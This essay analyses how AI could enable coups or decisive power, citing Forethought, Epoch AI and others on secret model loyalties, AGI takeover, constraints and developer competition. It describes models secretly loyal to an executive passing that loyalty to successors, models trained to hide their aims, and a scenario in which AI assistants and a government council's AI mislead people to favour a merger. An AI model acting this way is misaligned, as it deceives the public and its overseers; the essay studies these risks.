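Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how that could happen. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI could remove this protection in three ways:

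- **Open loyalty.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the president, with no clear rule about what they should do when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive whose AI systems have replaced the researchers could tell them to make the next models secretly loyal. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the army buys.
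- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have far better AI than anyone else for hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The number of AI developers matters, but Forethought considers the risk of a coup using AI serious even with several equally capable companies. Its argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts, and coups that rely on loyal AI systems would also require governments or armies to use those systems widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but so far such deception is basic and easy to detect.

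A successful coup would give someone control of only one country. But if that country led in AI, the same person would command both its models and its armed forces.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more direct route to decisive power, in which whoever runs the first AGI project decides whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI quickly improves itself far beyond human ability, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. The note is a work in progress and presents this as one possibility among several.

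A private company is the least likely to gain decisive power, because its government can watch it and take it over. A national project doesn't have that problem, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless it shared its model. An alliance that included all the important chip-making countries would be harder to threaten. Forethought still prefers such an alliance, because the members could restrain one another. That preference is reasonable only if they would do so effectively, since the alliance would remove much of the outside pressure.

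### What could stop the leader

Physical constraints would slow the leader down. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, roughly five times as long as the lead from merging five equal developers. Rivals could therefore catch up in software before the leader had finished one new site. Weapons also need factories, materials and trained operators. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, but Germany's tanks and aircraft would soon have run short of fuel and parts that the older world couldn't supply. These delays don't protect against hacking or persuasion, which need no construction.

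Growing rich enough to dominate would usually take even longer. Hadshar considers a country or company that outgrows the rest of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would produce half the world's output after about five years and 99% after about 24. Other countries would have time to copy its methods or restrict its trade.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to decisive power. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez, two guests think AI is unlikely to make a first strike reliable, because nobody can test one against the real target. Even if an attack destroyed 95% of a rival's 400 warheads, the remaining 20 could destroy many of the attacker's cities. Attacks on the networks that link leaders to their weapons might be more effective. But nuclear weapons give little protection against a coup, because whoever takes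 over the country also gains control of its arsenal.

The leading developer also depends on companies and governments that control chips, electricity and the places where AI is used. If a supplier noticed in time that a developer was trying to seize power, it could refuse to help. This protection would weaken if the same company or government controlled the chips, the models and the armed forces that used them.

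### Whether two or three developers are enough

Suppose everyone outside the leading developer pooled their chips and methods against it. At a fiftyfold yearly rate of progress, the leader would need 50 times their combined compute, or 98% of the total, to stay a year ahead. Even a six-month lead would require 88%. By this measure, ordinary consolidation would fall far short of giving anyone a decisive advantage. The leader could keep its lead with much less compute if only its own research sped up.

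A third developer helps because it gives the second one an ally. If three developers are equal, any two can pool their compute and be about two months ahead of the third. If there are only two developers, the one that falls behind has nobody to join. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would work well, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. The partners would also have to make their software run on each other's chips, and to realise in time that the leader had a much stronger unreleased model.

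Several developers can also check each other's work. Suppose each rival has an even, independent chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model that the army wants to buy. With three developers, both rivals would miss it a quarter of the time, and this would rise to half the time if only one rival were left to check. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

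Competition among several developers doesn't keep prices down if they collude. Suppose *N* developers agree to charge the monopoly price and share the profit equally. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one month, and then a price war leaves everyone with no profit. Keeping the agreement pays if a dollar of next month's profit is worth at least 1 − 1/*N* dollars today. That is 50 cents for two developers, 67 cents for three and 80 cents for five. Most companies value next month's dollar at nearly a full dollar, so in theory even five developers could keep prices high. In practice, trailing developers outside the agreement, differences between products and competition law make collusion harder.

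Developers might also collude to gain political power. Hadshar imagines two companies, Apex and Paradox, whose merger would give them 60% of the compute used for AI in the United States. When the president proposes blocking it, a government council that runs on Apex's AI produces economic models that predict collapse and China overtaking the United States. People who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest, because most of the assistants come from the same two companies. The proposal fails, and the executives of both companies then gradually gain control of the council without needing to use force.

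A plot to seize power is harder to sustain than an agreement to keep prices high, because each partner has to worry that the other will use a slightly better model to take all the power for itself, and either can expose the plot. But in Hadshar's story, no individual step looks like a plot, so there may be nothing obvious to expose.

It also matters where the remaining developers are. Three American developers could inspect each other's models and give the army a choice of supplier, but a president could demand access to all three. A strong Chinese developer would make it harder for the United States to dominate the world, but would do little to prevent a coup in Washington. Protecting against both dangers requires several developers, in more than one country, that don't all depend on the same chip supplier.
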